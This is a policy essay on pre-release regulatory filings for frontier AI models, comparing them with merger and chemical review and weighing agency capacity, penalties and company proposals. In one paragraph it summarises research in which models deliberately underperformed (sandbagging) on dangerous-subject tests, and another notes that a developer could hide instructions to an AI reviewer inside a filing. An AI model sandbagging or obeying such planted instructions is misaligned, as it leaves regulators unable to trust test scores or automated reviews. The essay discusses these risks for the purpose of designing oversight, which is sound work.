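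Testers may also give the model less help than an attacker would. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and cheap further training. It estimated that most improved results on relevant tests as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. A one-hour test without software tools is therefore poor evidence of the risk from an attacker who gives the model those tools and a week to work.

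A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while largely maintaining their scores on harmless ones. The team also trained models to hide specific knowledge unless the user supplied a password. The experiments show that a model can score low on dangerous subjects and normally on others, though they don't show that models sandbag without being told to. A dishonest developer could use the same methods, and regulators couldn't detect this from the published scores alone.

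A developer should therefore report, along with its scores, what tools the model had and whether testers trained it further to bring out the skill being tested. These details let an expert judge how hard the developer tried, though they don't prove that a score is right.

### Better forms and better evidence

A template is the cheapest remedy, and it works well against blank fields. It can do more if it asks for information that someone can check. ECHA, for example, replaced a free-text description of the test material with structured information on its composition. An AI form could ask for a digital fingerprint of the weights that the developer tested. A computer calculates this short code from a file, and the code changes if the file does. An auditor could compare it with the fingerprint of the released model to see whether the two models were the same. If they differed, the developer would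 have to explain why the old results still applied.

The most promising way to deal with vague answers is to copy Item 4(c). A developer would attach any analyses of severe risk that its officers or directors received when they decided to release the model, including any objections from staff. This would take little work, because the documents already exist. If the safety team told the chief executive that a hacking test was too easy, the agency would know not to trust the score.

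A requirement to submit internal documents would certainly lead some executives to ask for less in writing, or some lawyers to draft memos with the regulator in mind. But merger lawyers have warned their clients about Item 4(c) for decades, and companies still write revealing documents because people who make large decisions need honest advice. The requirement should cover only documents that reached senior management, or the agency would receive every chat message about the model.

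### Signatures, audits and insiders

KKR executives certified filings under penalty of perjury, but this didn't prevent the alleged omissions. It did make them easier to pursue, because the person who signed for TalentNeuron could hardly deny knowing about the report. Officer certification is therefore worth requiring, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

An outside auditor can look for what the company left out, but only if the law requires it. Khan notes that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its reports were complete. A more useful audit would start from the company's logs of every dangerous-capability test it ran, then check that the filing mentions each important result. The company would still choose and pay the auditor, so the agency should repeat some of the auditor's work.

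The value of such spot checks depends on the penalty. If a company gains G by leaving something out, and a check has a chance p of catching it, the penalty must exceed G/p to outweigh the gain on average. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain, and with a 20% chance, more than five times. Under REACH, checks deter little at either rate, because a failed check usually results in an order to supply data that the company already had to provide.

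California's AI law has a similar problem. If hiding a bad test result lets a developer avoid a month's delay that would cost it $20 million, a single $1 million penalty won't deter it, even if detection is certain. The HSR maximum of $53,088 a day adds up to $19.4 million in a year, which is much closer to what the developer would gain.

Employees can detect omissions more easily than inspectors can, because the people who ran a test know if its result was left out of the filing. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. That covers the evaluation team, but not necessarily an engineer elsewhere who notices that the company tested the wrong version. The protection should extend to anyone who reports a false or incomplete filing, including contractors, who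 often do the testing.

### A clock that waits for a complete filing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the waiting period for a merger doesn't start until the filing is complete. This gives companies a strong reason to send everything the first time, because any gap delays their own deal. The rule can't work under current American AI laws, which have no waiting period. A law that required a full filing 30 days before release could add the rule in one sentence.

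An agency could stall a release by repeatedly calling the filing incomplete, which would turn a notification requirement into a licence without any vote by the legislature. To prevent this, the law should define completeness as the presence of listed items and give the agency perhaps five working days to name any that are missing. The 30-day period would then run even if officials thought some of the answers were poor, though they could still ask questions during it.

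The law should make an exception for concealment. If the agency later discovered that a developer had knowingly withheld or altered a required document, the waiting period would count as never having started, and daily penalties would run from the release date. A developer that made an honest mistake would only have to correct it.

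## How many filings an agency can review

A 30-day review period is useful only if someone competent reads the filing in that time. Merger and chemicals agencies both receive more filings than they can study closely. The merger agencies let nearly every deal go ahead after a quick look, while EPA must make a finding on every new chemical and has hundreds waiting for review.

### Merger filings

Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The number has stayed near 2,000 for most of the past decade, apart from a surge in 2021 and 2022. The percentages in the table leave out deals for which the agencies had no power to issue a second request.

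| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of deals | Early terminations granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 3.0% | 1,102 of 1,374 requests |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 of 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 of 2,124 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 of 1,345 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | None of 780 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 of 858 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 of 911 |

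In 2025 the agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of deals. They took enforcement action against 18, including two that companies hadn't reported under the HSR Act.

Reported deals more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, but second requests rose by only 38%. The agencies issued fewer second requests in 2022, when 3,152 deals were reported, than in 2016, when 1,832 were. The extra deals may have been less worrying than usual, or the agencies may have had no investigators to spare, but the figures don't show which. Either way, the surge didn't create a backlog, because a deal can close after 30 days whether or not anyone has studied it.

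The surge did affect early termination, in which the agencies end the waiting period early for a harmless deal. They used to grant about three-quarters of requests. In February 2021 they suspended the practice, citing the volume of filings and the change of administration, and they resumed it only in February 2025. Filings had fallen below their 2016 level by 2023, so workload can't explain the whole suspension. But it makes sense for an overloaded agency to drop this service first, because an official has to decide to end each wait early, and without that decision the 30 days run out on their own.

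Merger filing fees brought in $564 million in 2025, more than the $462 million that the two merger agencies spent on all antitrust work. The same deals would have raised about $310 million under the fee scale that Congress replaced in 2022. Yet the agencies' antitrust spending fell by about a tenth in 2025, because Congress decides separately how much they may spend.

### New chemicals

EPA's caseload is much smaller. In fiscal year 2024, it received 192 notices for new chemicals and 242 requests for exemptions, according to the Government Accountability Office's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). From 2010 to 2015, it received more than twice as many filings, with totals of 1,028 to 1,135 a year including exemptions, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*.

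Even so, GAO reported in 2023 that since 2017 EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. Between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days, depending on the year. Slow reviews mattered less before the 2016 amendments, when a company could normally start production without a decision.

The backlog, including exemptions, has barely moved this year, from 584 in January 2026 to 571 on June 1, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). In late May, 416 of the 453 pending notices were past 90 days and 307 were more than a year old, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page from the American Chemistry Council, an industry group that wants faster reviews.

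EPA officials blame a shortage of staff and money. They told GAO that the chemicals office had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in 2022 and needed 374. The division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors in June 2022, so two resignations could have stopped an essential part of every review.

The 2016 law requires EPA to make a finding on every notice, instead of about 20% of them. EPA also argues that this increased its workload about fivefold, which would be right if companies had kept filing at the old rate, but they now file far fewer notices. In the three years before the change, EPA received about 660 notices a year, not counting exemptions, which implies roughly 130 findings a year. In 2024 it received 192 notices, so it owed about 50% more findings than before the law. The increase was much larger in the early years, with 450 notices in 2017, and EPA has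 never cleared the backlog from that period.

Companies cause some of the delay. When a manufacturer sends missing data late, EPA often has to redo its risk assessment, which can add months. Of the 427 notices pending on April 1, 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The rest, more than two-thirds, were with EPA, although *Myths and facts on TSCA’s case review and reauthorization timelines*, a fact sheet from the environmental group EDF, holds industry responsible for most delays.

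GAO's 2025 report also cites poor management. It found that the new chemicals division didn't follow most of the practices GAO recommends for running a program, and that its draft strategic plan didn't identify the resources each goal would need. More staff alone might not have solved the problem.

EPA disputes that it has missed its deadlines, because in almost every late case the company had agreed to suspend the 90-day clock. These suspensions are formally voluntary, but a company that refuses one may get a restrictive order based on whatever information EPA already has. An AI developer with an important launch coming would face similar pressure to agree to a pause, so an AI law should limit how long pauses can last and require the agency to publish how many it uses.

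The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) handles the volume of registrations by checking the quality of a sample. By its own count, it had checked more than 15,000 registrations by the end of 2023, about 21% of those that require full data.

### What the AI testers have to work with

The main American testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, the full $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The merger agencies spend 46 times as much on antitrust.

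A House bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient. He offered amendments to authorize $100 million and remove the cap on technical experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That averages about 16 a year since the Biden administration set up CAISI's predecessor in late 2023. The count doesn't show how thorough the assessments were, and outsiders have recently had little chance to find out. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the unit as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and no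 longer published its research.

Britain's AI Security Institute is larger. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested more than 30 models since late 2023. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and their work covered far more than frontier models.

Executive Order 14409 gives federal agencies 30 days to examine a model that a company voluntarily submits. But the order provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and it leaves unclear what resources the technical work will get.

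### How many reviewers a law would need

The workload depends mostly on what counts as a release. Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If each makes six significant releases a year, the agency receives 30 filings a year. If each has five models on the market and must file for each model's monthly update, the agency receives 300.

Suppose a full review takes six person-weeks, including some testing, and a reviewer works 45 weeks a year. An agency would then need 30 × 6 ÷ 45 = 4 reviewers for 30 filings a year, and 40 reviewers for 300. A thorough test of a model's biological or hacking skills could take much longer than six person-weeks.

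Little's law relates these numbers to waiting times. If a queue is neither growing nor shrinking, the number of open cases equals the number arriving per year multiplied by the average time, in years, from arrival to completion.

EPA had 427 notices pending in April 2025 and had received 192 in the previous fiscal year, which implies an average wait of 427 ÷ 192, or about 2.2 years. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a review by the practising lawyers Prero, Culleen and colleagues, gives a similar figure of "multiple years". To meet a 90-day limit at the same rate of arrivals, EPA could have only about 47 notices pending at a time.

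EPA reached that point by gradually falling behind. From June 2016 to April 2025, it had 2,694 notices to review and completed 2,267, or 84%. The remaining 427 now amount to more than two years' worth of new notices.

The table applies the same law to AI.

| Filings a year | Reviewers needed | Filings in hand if each takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 36 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 300 | 40 | 25 |

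An agency with four reviewers, enough for the 30 filings a year it expected, would fall behind by six a year if it received 36. If it started with no backlog, it would have 2.5 filings waiting after five months. From then on, a new filing would wait more than 30 days.

Some months would also be busier than average. AI companies often release models soon after their rivals do, and if all five filed in the same month, the agency would have 30 person-weeks of work. Four reviewers would need seven and a half weeks to finish it. The agency would need seven reviewers to meet the 30-day limit, and they would have much less to do in a quiet month. Monthly merger filings vary even more, from 57 deals in May 2020 to 575 in November 2021.

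If the same four reviewers received 300 filings, they could spend three working days on each, which is enough to read a filing but not to test a model. If they did full reviews instead, they would finish 30 a year and leave 270. Under a merger-style default, those 270 models would be deployed without a review. Under a TSCA-style default, they would be held back, and by the end of the first year a new filing would have to wait nine years. A legislature would be unlikely to tolerate that, so the agency would probably start approving models it hadn't examined.

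### Short forms and triage

EPA's experience shows that a shorter form for minor cases isn't enough to prevent a backlog. The agency is supposed to decide low-volume exemption requests in 30 days. In April 2025 it had 137 exemption requests of all kinds pending and had completed 190 in the previous fiscal year, which by Little's law implies an average wait of nearly nine months. EPA acknowledged that low-volume requests had been accumulating for four years. These requests were smaller than full notices, but each still needed a risk assessment and a decision. An AI agency would avoid this problem only if developers that file a short form could proceed without waiting for a reply.

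EPA later made progress by grouping low-volume applications, having specialists review different parts of an application at the same time, and contacting applicants early about apparent mistakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. An AI agency could copy all three methods. For example, it could group a large model with the smaller versions distilled from it and review them together. But EPA had also credited grouping with reducing its backlog under Administrator Scott Pruitt, during President Trump's first term, and the backlog came back.

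Claims that reviews are getting faster can also be misleading. Prero and colleagues find it promising that 18 chemicals that EPA both received and decided in fiscal year 2025 waited less than six months on average. But because both dates had to fall within the same year, no chemical in that group could have waited more than a year, however slow EPA was with the rest.

An agency saves far more time by triaging filings by risk than by shortening the form. The merger agencies already concentrate on large deals. In 2025 they issued second requests in 21% of deals above $10 billion and in 0.7% of those below $300 million. An AI agency could give a full review to models that score much higher than their predecessors on dangerous tasks, come from a developer that has filed misleading information before, or will be released with open weights.

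Suppose that 30 of the 300 filings get a full review and an official spends half a day on each of the other 270. That takes 207 person-weeks, or about five reviewers instead of 40. Developers will learn which answers avoid a full review, so the agency should also pick some of the minor filings at random for one. Checking 5% of them this way would discourage developers from describing major releases as minor ones, and it would take only two more reviewers, for a total of seven.

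### Fees

Fees can pay for reviewers, but they can also discourage filing. In October 2018, EPA raised the fee for a new chemical notice from $2,500 to $16,000. Submissions in 2019 fell to about half the previous year's rate, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023). The fee may not have caused the whole drop, because companies were also adjusting to slower and less predictable reviews. EPA collected only about 13% of what it called an "artificially low" estimate of the program's cost, although the law allowed it to recover up to 25%.

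A fee that deters a small chemical company wouldn't deter a frontier developer. If filing fees covered CAISI's entire proposed $20 million budget, each of 30 filings would cost about $670,000. A company making six releases a year would pay $4 million, or 1.2% of the $333 million that the smallest "large developer" under the FRONTIER Act spends on AI development. Companies already pay filing fees of more than $2 million for the largest mergers.

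An annual fee based on spending would be better than a charge for each filing, because a filing charge would give developers a reason to combine releases or describe a new model as an update. The law should also let the agency keep and spend the money, since the merger agencies' experience shows that high fees don't guarantee a larger budget. An agency might become too friendly with five companies that pay its salaries. Setting the fee by formula in the statute would reduce that risk, because the companies couldn't bargain over the amount.

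### Outside assessors and automated review

Governments could also pass some of the work to private assessors. But Khan thinks that, with only about five labs to assess, using government assessors could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. The main difficulty with private assessors is independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

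Outsiders can help without judging any particular model by writing good tests, which can save work on every later review. In October 2026, the AI data company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a test's author may have a conflict of interest. Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, so officials should check such tests before relying on them.

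AI could also read the filings. It could find missing items in minutes, flag scores that contradict an earlier filing, or detect a safety argument copied from a previous model's filing. But if reading takes one week of a six-week review, automating all of it would save only a sixth of the work. Automating the tests would save more, but experts would still have to judge how far to trust the results.

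Automated reading has other weaknesses. A developer could run a similar tool on its own draft and reword the filing until the tool raised no concerns. It could also hide instructions to the reviewing model in the filing. The agency might even be using a model made by the company under review. And since AI makes long documents easy to write, filings could grow as quickly as the agency's ability to read them. A page limit would help. Officials should also read at least the summary and the worst test results themselves.

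### Sharing reviews between governments

Several governments often review the same merger. The FTC required the software companies Synopsys and Ansys to sell some assets before merging. Authorities in Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea also reviewed the deal, and all of them concluded that the remedy resolved their concerns. These separate reviews let each authority assess its own market. There is less reason to repeat a review of an AI model's ability to write malware, which hardly varies from one country to the next.

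Governments could share the tests and keep their decisions separate. Suppose that each review takes six person-weeks, four of them for testing, and that the United States, Britain and the EU each review the same 30 models a year. Working separately, they would need 540 person-weeks. With one shared set of tests, they would need 120 for testing and 180 for their own decisions, which is 44% less in total.

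Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to governments sharing their testing. The American benchmark for hacking is classified, and a government may not want allies to know which attacks it can detect. A developer might also refuse to let one government pass its models' test results to another. Sharing would be easiest for tests of safeguards, such as attempts to find jailbreaks, which require few state secrets. Governments should still repeat a few of each other's tests, because a mistake in a shared test would give all of them the wrong result.

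### Are there too few developers for this to matter?

For the most part, a government can easily keep up with five companies if the law covers only major releases. Thirty filings a year is a small caseload, and it would be smaller still if Kumar and Manning's forecast of about 15 new models a year near the frontier is right.

But four reviewers can't be experts in everything. An agency needs people who understand hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and the security of model weights. It would need 12 reviewers to have two specialists in each field, so that one resignation doesn't stop the work. They could work 540 person-weeks a year, three times what 30 filings require, and could handle all five companies filing in the same month, provided the work wasn't all in one specialty. At $250,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, although the computing for their tests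 could cost much more.

Reviewers may be harder to hire than to pay for, because they can earn far more at the companies they would be reviewing. The number of filings could also grow quickly if lawmakers required one for every update or lowered the compute threshold. A legislature that wants to do either should first work out how many more reviewers the agency would need, and fund them before the filings arrive.

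## What a regulator can do after receiving a filing

Even an agency with enough reviewers needs legal powers to act on what its reviewers find. These powers range in strength from keeping the filing on record to forbidding the release.

### Eight powers

| Power | What it adds to notice | Evidence the agency should need | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and store | A record to compare with later filings and incidents | None | Secrecy rules |
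| Ask questions | Explanations and missing results | A gap or contradiction in the filing | Limits on the scope and number of requests |
| Test the model | Results that the developer didn't produce | None for the most capable models | Tests on the developer's servers; a chance to correct mistakes |
| Share warnings | Time for likely victims to prepare | A credible result, even an uncertain one | A chance to comment first |
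| Delay release for a fixed time | Time to finish a test | A specific unanswered question about severe harm | Written reasons and an end date |
| Impose conditions | A safer release | Evidence that the condition would reduce a particular danger | A right to propose a cheaper fix |
| Suspend in an emergency | A halt, even after release | Signs of severe harm in the near future | Early expiry, a hearing and a court |
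| Refuse | A lasting ban | Failure to meet a published standard | A full appeal |

If an agency only stores the filing, asks questions, tests the model or warns others, the developer still decides when to release the model, so an official's mistake does the developer fairly little harm. Warnings are particularly worthwhile because a hospital or software company can start preparing before anyone is sure of the danger. But each person who receives a warning could leak it.

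Attaching conditions to a model's release is often better than delaying it, since the danger usually comes from one use of the model. The EPA already permits many new chemicals on restricted terms. But a company close to a launch may agree to almost any condition, so the regulator should have to name the danger that each one addresses.

The main difference between a suspension and a refusal is that a suspension expires unless the government justifies it again, while a refusal stays in force until the developer persuades someone to lift it.

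### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would let the government test models but not block their release. Once CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine their dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish both the findings and its response.

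CAISI would have a statutory deadline, although the blueprint doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This would still be a waiting period, because the developer couldn't release the model until CAISI finished or the deadline passed.

Khan thinks the blueprint would create something closer to a well-funded government red team than a gate that could block deployment. Khan argues that it is weakest against catastrophes because neither publishing a warning nor suing the developer afterwards would undo one. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that a stronger CAISI can shift safety towards preventing harm. Under the blueprint, CAISI could do that only by persuading the developer. Persuasion has worked when government testers found jailbreaks, but the developers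 had volunteered for those tests.

### Anthropic's plan

In June 2026, Anthropic published two versions of its position on what a regulator should be able to do. In one of them, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high safety standards. This power would cover only the risks of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

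The company's *Advanced AI Framework* is more tentative. In it, Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a menu of options and says they could begin with a lighter version. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer hadn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The outside evaluator wasn't independent or qualified.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
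- The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting an agency that can block a release from its first day. That description fits the essay better than it fits the framework, which has no waiting period and requires a system card only when the developer releases the model. The framework also doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation of each model before release. Evaluators would mainly review a risk report that developers publish every six months, so the agency might often have to reverse a release instead of blocking it.

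Some options would strongly protect developers. One would require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with a faster process or temporary orders for imminent dangers. Another would prohibit the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect a company from an official with a grudge, but it would also prevent a competent official from acting on a risk the evaluator missed.

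### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no waiting period, but it would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

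A final order would require a written finding that sets out the facts. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, with a new finding for each renewal. If the developer had asked for a hearing, the Secretary couldn't issue a final order before deciding the case. If the Secretary never decided, the provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. Inaction would therefore favour the developer, even in an emergency.

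Companies have weaker protection against a bad provisional order. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and no court could review the order before a final order followed, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, a company could lose six weeks of sales without a judge ever deciding whether the order was justified.

ARI's proposed emergency orders would lapse much sooner, after 72 hours, unless the government asked a court to extend them. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit, and the government would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. This protects better against abuse, but three days is very little time to prepare a case about an unfamiliar model.

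The bill is also unclear about what "imminent" means. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which perhaps doesn't require the attack itself to be present or impending. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year might therefore qualify today. A court could read the phrase more narrowly, and Congress should say which meaning it intends.

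An order can apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order through distillation.

The emergency process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over restrictions imposed any other way. This would help prevent a repeat of June 2026, when federal restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models created what ARI calls a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". But an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, might be able to avoid this limit.

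### Google's plan

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would give much of the regulatory work to a private body funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to this body that it had followed its safety framework and applied suitable testing standards. Auditors would check the developer's procedures once a year and report confidentially. Government agencies would separately get early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive fields. Google doesn't specify whether the private body could stop a release.

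Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers start by voluntarily submitting models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would amount to a licensing requirement. Hassabis doesn't say what would happen if the reviewers were late.

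Both plans borrow from FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Lawfare traces the idea of an AI version to an April proposal. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that such a body could prevent a company from selling its product at all, by expelling the company or blocking a model. A private regulator would therefore need the same limits as a government one, including published reasons for its decisions and access to a court.

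### What the developers stand to gain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have an interest in the rules they propose because they would be subject to them. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company could release its models no matter how critical CAISI's findings were. Google's proposal would put industry representatives on the regulator's board. The evaluations in Anthropic's plan would be easier for a large company to afford than for a small one, although the plan covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

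This doesn't make the proposals wrong, since OpenAI's would delay its own releases and Anthropic's could block its own. The more serious concern is who designs the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies on ways to measure AI's ability to improve itself, and Khan points out that whoever defines such a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. The companies' expertise is hard to replace, but CAISI could publish its methods and keep the final say over them.

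### If the agency says nothing

OpenAI's default is the same as in merger law, where the company can go ahead if the agency doesn't finish in time. The quality of the review then depends on the agency's speed, and a government that wants weaker oversight can get it by cutting the agency's budget. If the company instead can't release the model until the agency responds, the agency can block the release by delaying. An official who dislikes a company can hold its model for months without giving a reason that a court could examine.

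The better default depends on how much harm the extra time might prevent. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $20 million. Another month of review is worth that cost only if it reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by at least 2 percentage points. For a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.002 points (1 in 50,000) is enough. Delay also harms customers, which raises both thresholds, especially if they would have used the model to fix software or treat patients.

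This is a reason to let developers release most models if the regulator does not respond in time, but to hold back the few that could contribute to an enormous disaster. The law should identify those few by facts in the filing, such as a high score on a biology test or a plan to publish the weights. If it relied on an official's impression instead, holds could become the norm.

Khan suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline would lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. For example, the agency could extend its review once, by 30 days, if it explained in writing which question was still unanswered. That would help when a model is difficult to assess, but not when the agency is short of staff. An agency that was always behind would use the extension every time, and companies would come to treat the 30-day review as a 60-day one.

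### A worrying result on day 20

Suppose Heron 2's developer files on July 11 and plans to give its first customers access on August 10. By July 31, day 20 of the review, government testers have asked 40 people with no training in biology to each write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half used Heron 2 with its safeguards on, and the other half had only a search engine. Experts judge 9 of the 20 plans from the Heron 2 group workable, compared with 4 of the 20 from the search engine group.

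The difference is 25 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53. Heron 2 may give no help or a great deal. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 12 to 38 points, but that test would take another six weeks. Someone with a workable plan would still have to do difficult laboratory work to make a weapon.

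Under OpenAI's plan, with a 30-day deadline, CAISI could recommend a stronger filter on biology questions or waiting for the larger test. The developer could refuse both and release Heron 2 on August 10, as long as it published the finding and its response. Many companies would hesitate to announce that they had ignored a warning about biological weapons, especially since the plan would keep them liable for severe harms. But a company racing a rival could point out that the interval includes zero. Potential attackers could also learn from the published finding which model to try, so the publication requirement needs an exception.

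Under Anthropic's framework, what an agency can do about a test result depends on who ran the test. If the agency ran it on its own initiative and lawmakers had chosen the strictest limits on its discretion, it couldn't act on the result. If the government was serving as the independent evaluator, which Anthropic would eventually allow, a finding of significant risk would count as a violation. An uncertain result might not count, and the agency's best argument could then be that the evaluator hadn't had enough time, which is itself a violation. The agency might ask a court to stop the release until the larger test was finished, but it would have to convince the court that 30 days was too short.

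Under the FRONTIER Act, the review itself would be voluntary, and the developer could release Heron 2 on August 1 if nobody stopped it. The Secretary could give the developer a few days to fix the problem and then serve a provisional order, say on August 5. The order could last until September 19, long enough for the larger test. If the Secretary concluded from that test that there was no imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would have to lift the order. If the test confirmed the danger, a final order could follow.

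The provisional order could also allow Heron 2 to be released on August 10 with its biology answers blocked for everyone except approved laboratories. That is probably the best outcome in this case, because it does the developer little harm if the first result was a fluke. But under the bill, the Secretary might not have the result in time, because the only filing about the release is due on release day. Under OpenAI's plan, officials would have the result early but no power to act on it. A law that combined the bill's narrow orders with OpenAI's mandatory testing would handle this case better than either proposal.

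ARI wants companies' safety frameworks to require that a release stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This rule would stop the release of Heron 2 without an emergency order. It would also give great power to whoever can declare a dispute, so it would need a deadline for settling disputes.

### Penalties for releasing without notice

An advance filing requirement needs a penalty larger than the profit from ignoring it. The table compares the maximum penalties for a single 30-day violation. The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the bill and a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

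| Violation | Maximum penalty after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Closing a merger without filing, or before the HSR waiting period ends | $1.6 million |
| Failing to publish a report under California's SB 53 | $1 million |
| Failing to publish a report under the FRONTIER Act | $30 million |
| Defying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $300 million |

If an early release is worth $20 million a month to a developer, the developer gains about $667,000 a day. The HSR penalty would offset only 8% of that, and California's $1 million penalty would offset a day and a half of gains. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day would be enough to outweigh the gain. A public release is easy to notice, so the penalty doesn't have to be many times larger than the gain, as the penalty for hiding a test result does. Internal use is harder to detect than a public release and would need a larger penalty.

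Companies that close a merger early can face a daily fine, and a court can also undo the deal. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to withdraw a hosted model. Published weights can't be recalled, so the regulator would have to rely on the penalty alone to deter early release.

Anthropic proposes fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 1% would be $200 million. Fines that large should be reserved for deliberate violations, since a developer may miss a deadline after honestly miscounting its compute. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction for emergency orders. Anyone who violates one can face civil penalties, but only a willful violation can lead to prison, for up to ten years.

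### Free speech objections

In the United States, a developer could argue that a filing requirement violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The usual reply is that governments routinely require factual reports from companies, such as merger filings and chemical notices. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require advertisers to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services.

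A filing requirement is harder to defend under the First Amendment when it asks for opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court applied the First Amendment even though the reports would go to the state rather than the public. Requiring a compute figure or test score is therefore easier to defend than requiring an explanation of why a model's remaining risk is acceptable. A state could argue that an AI filing concerns a product's dangers, not the company's views on lawful speech, but that distinction may be harder to draw because a model's main product is often text.

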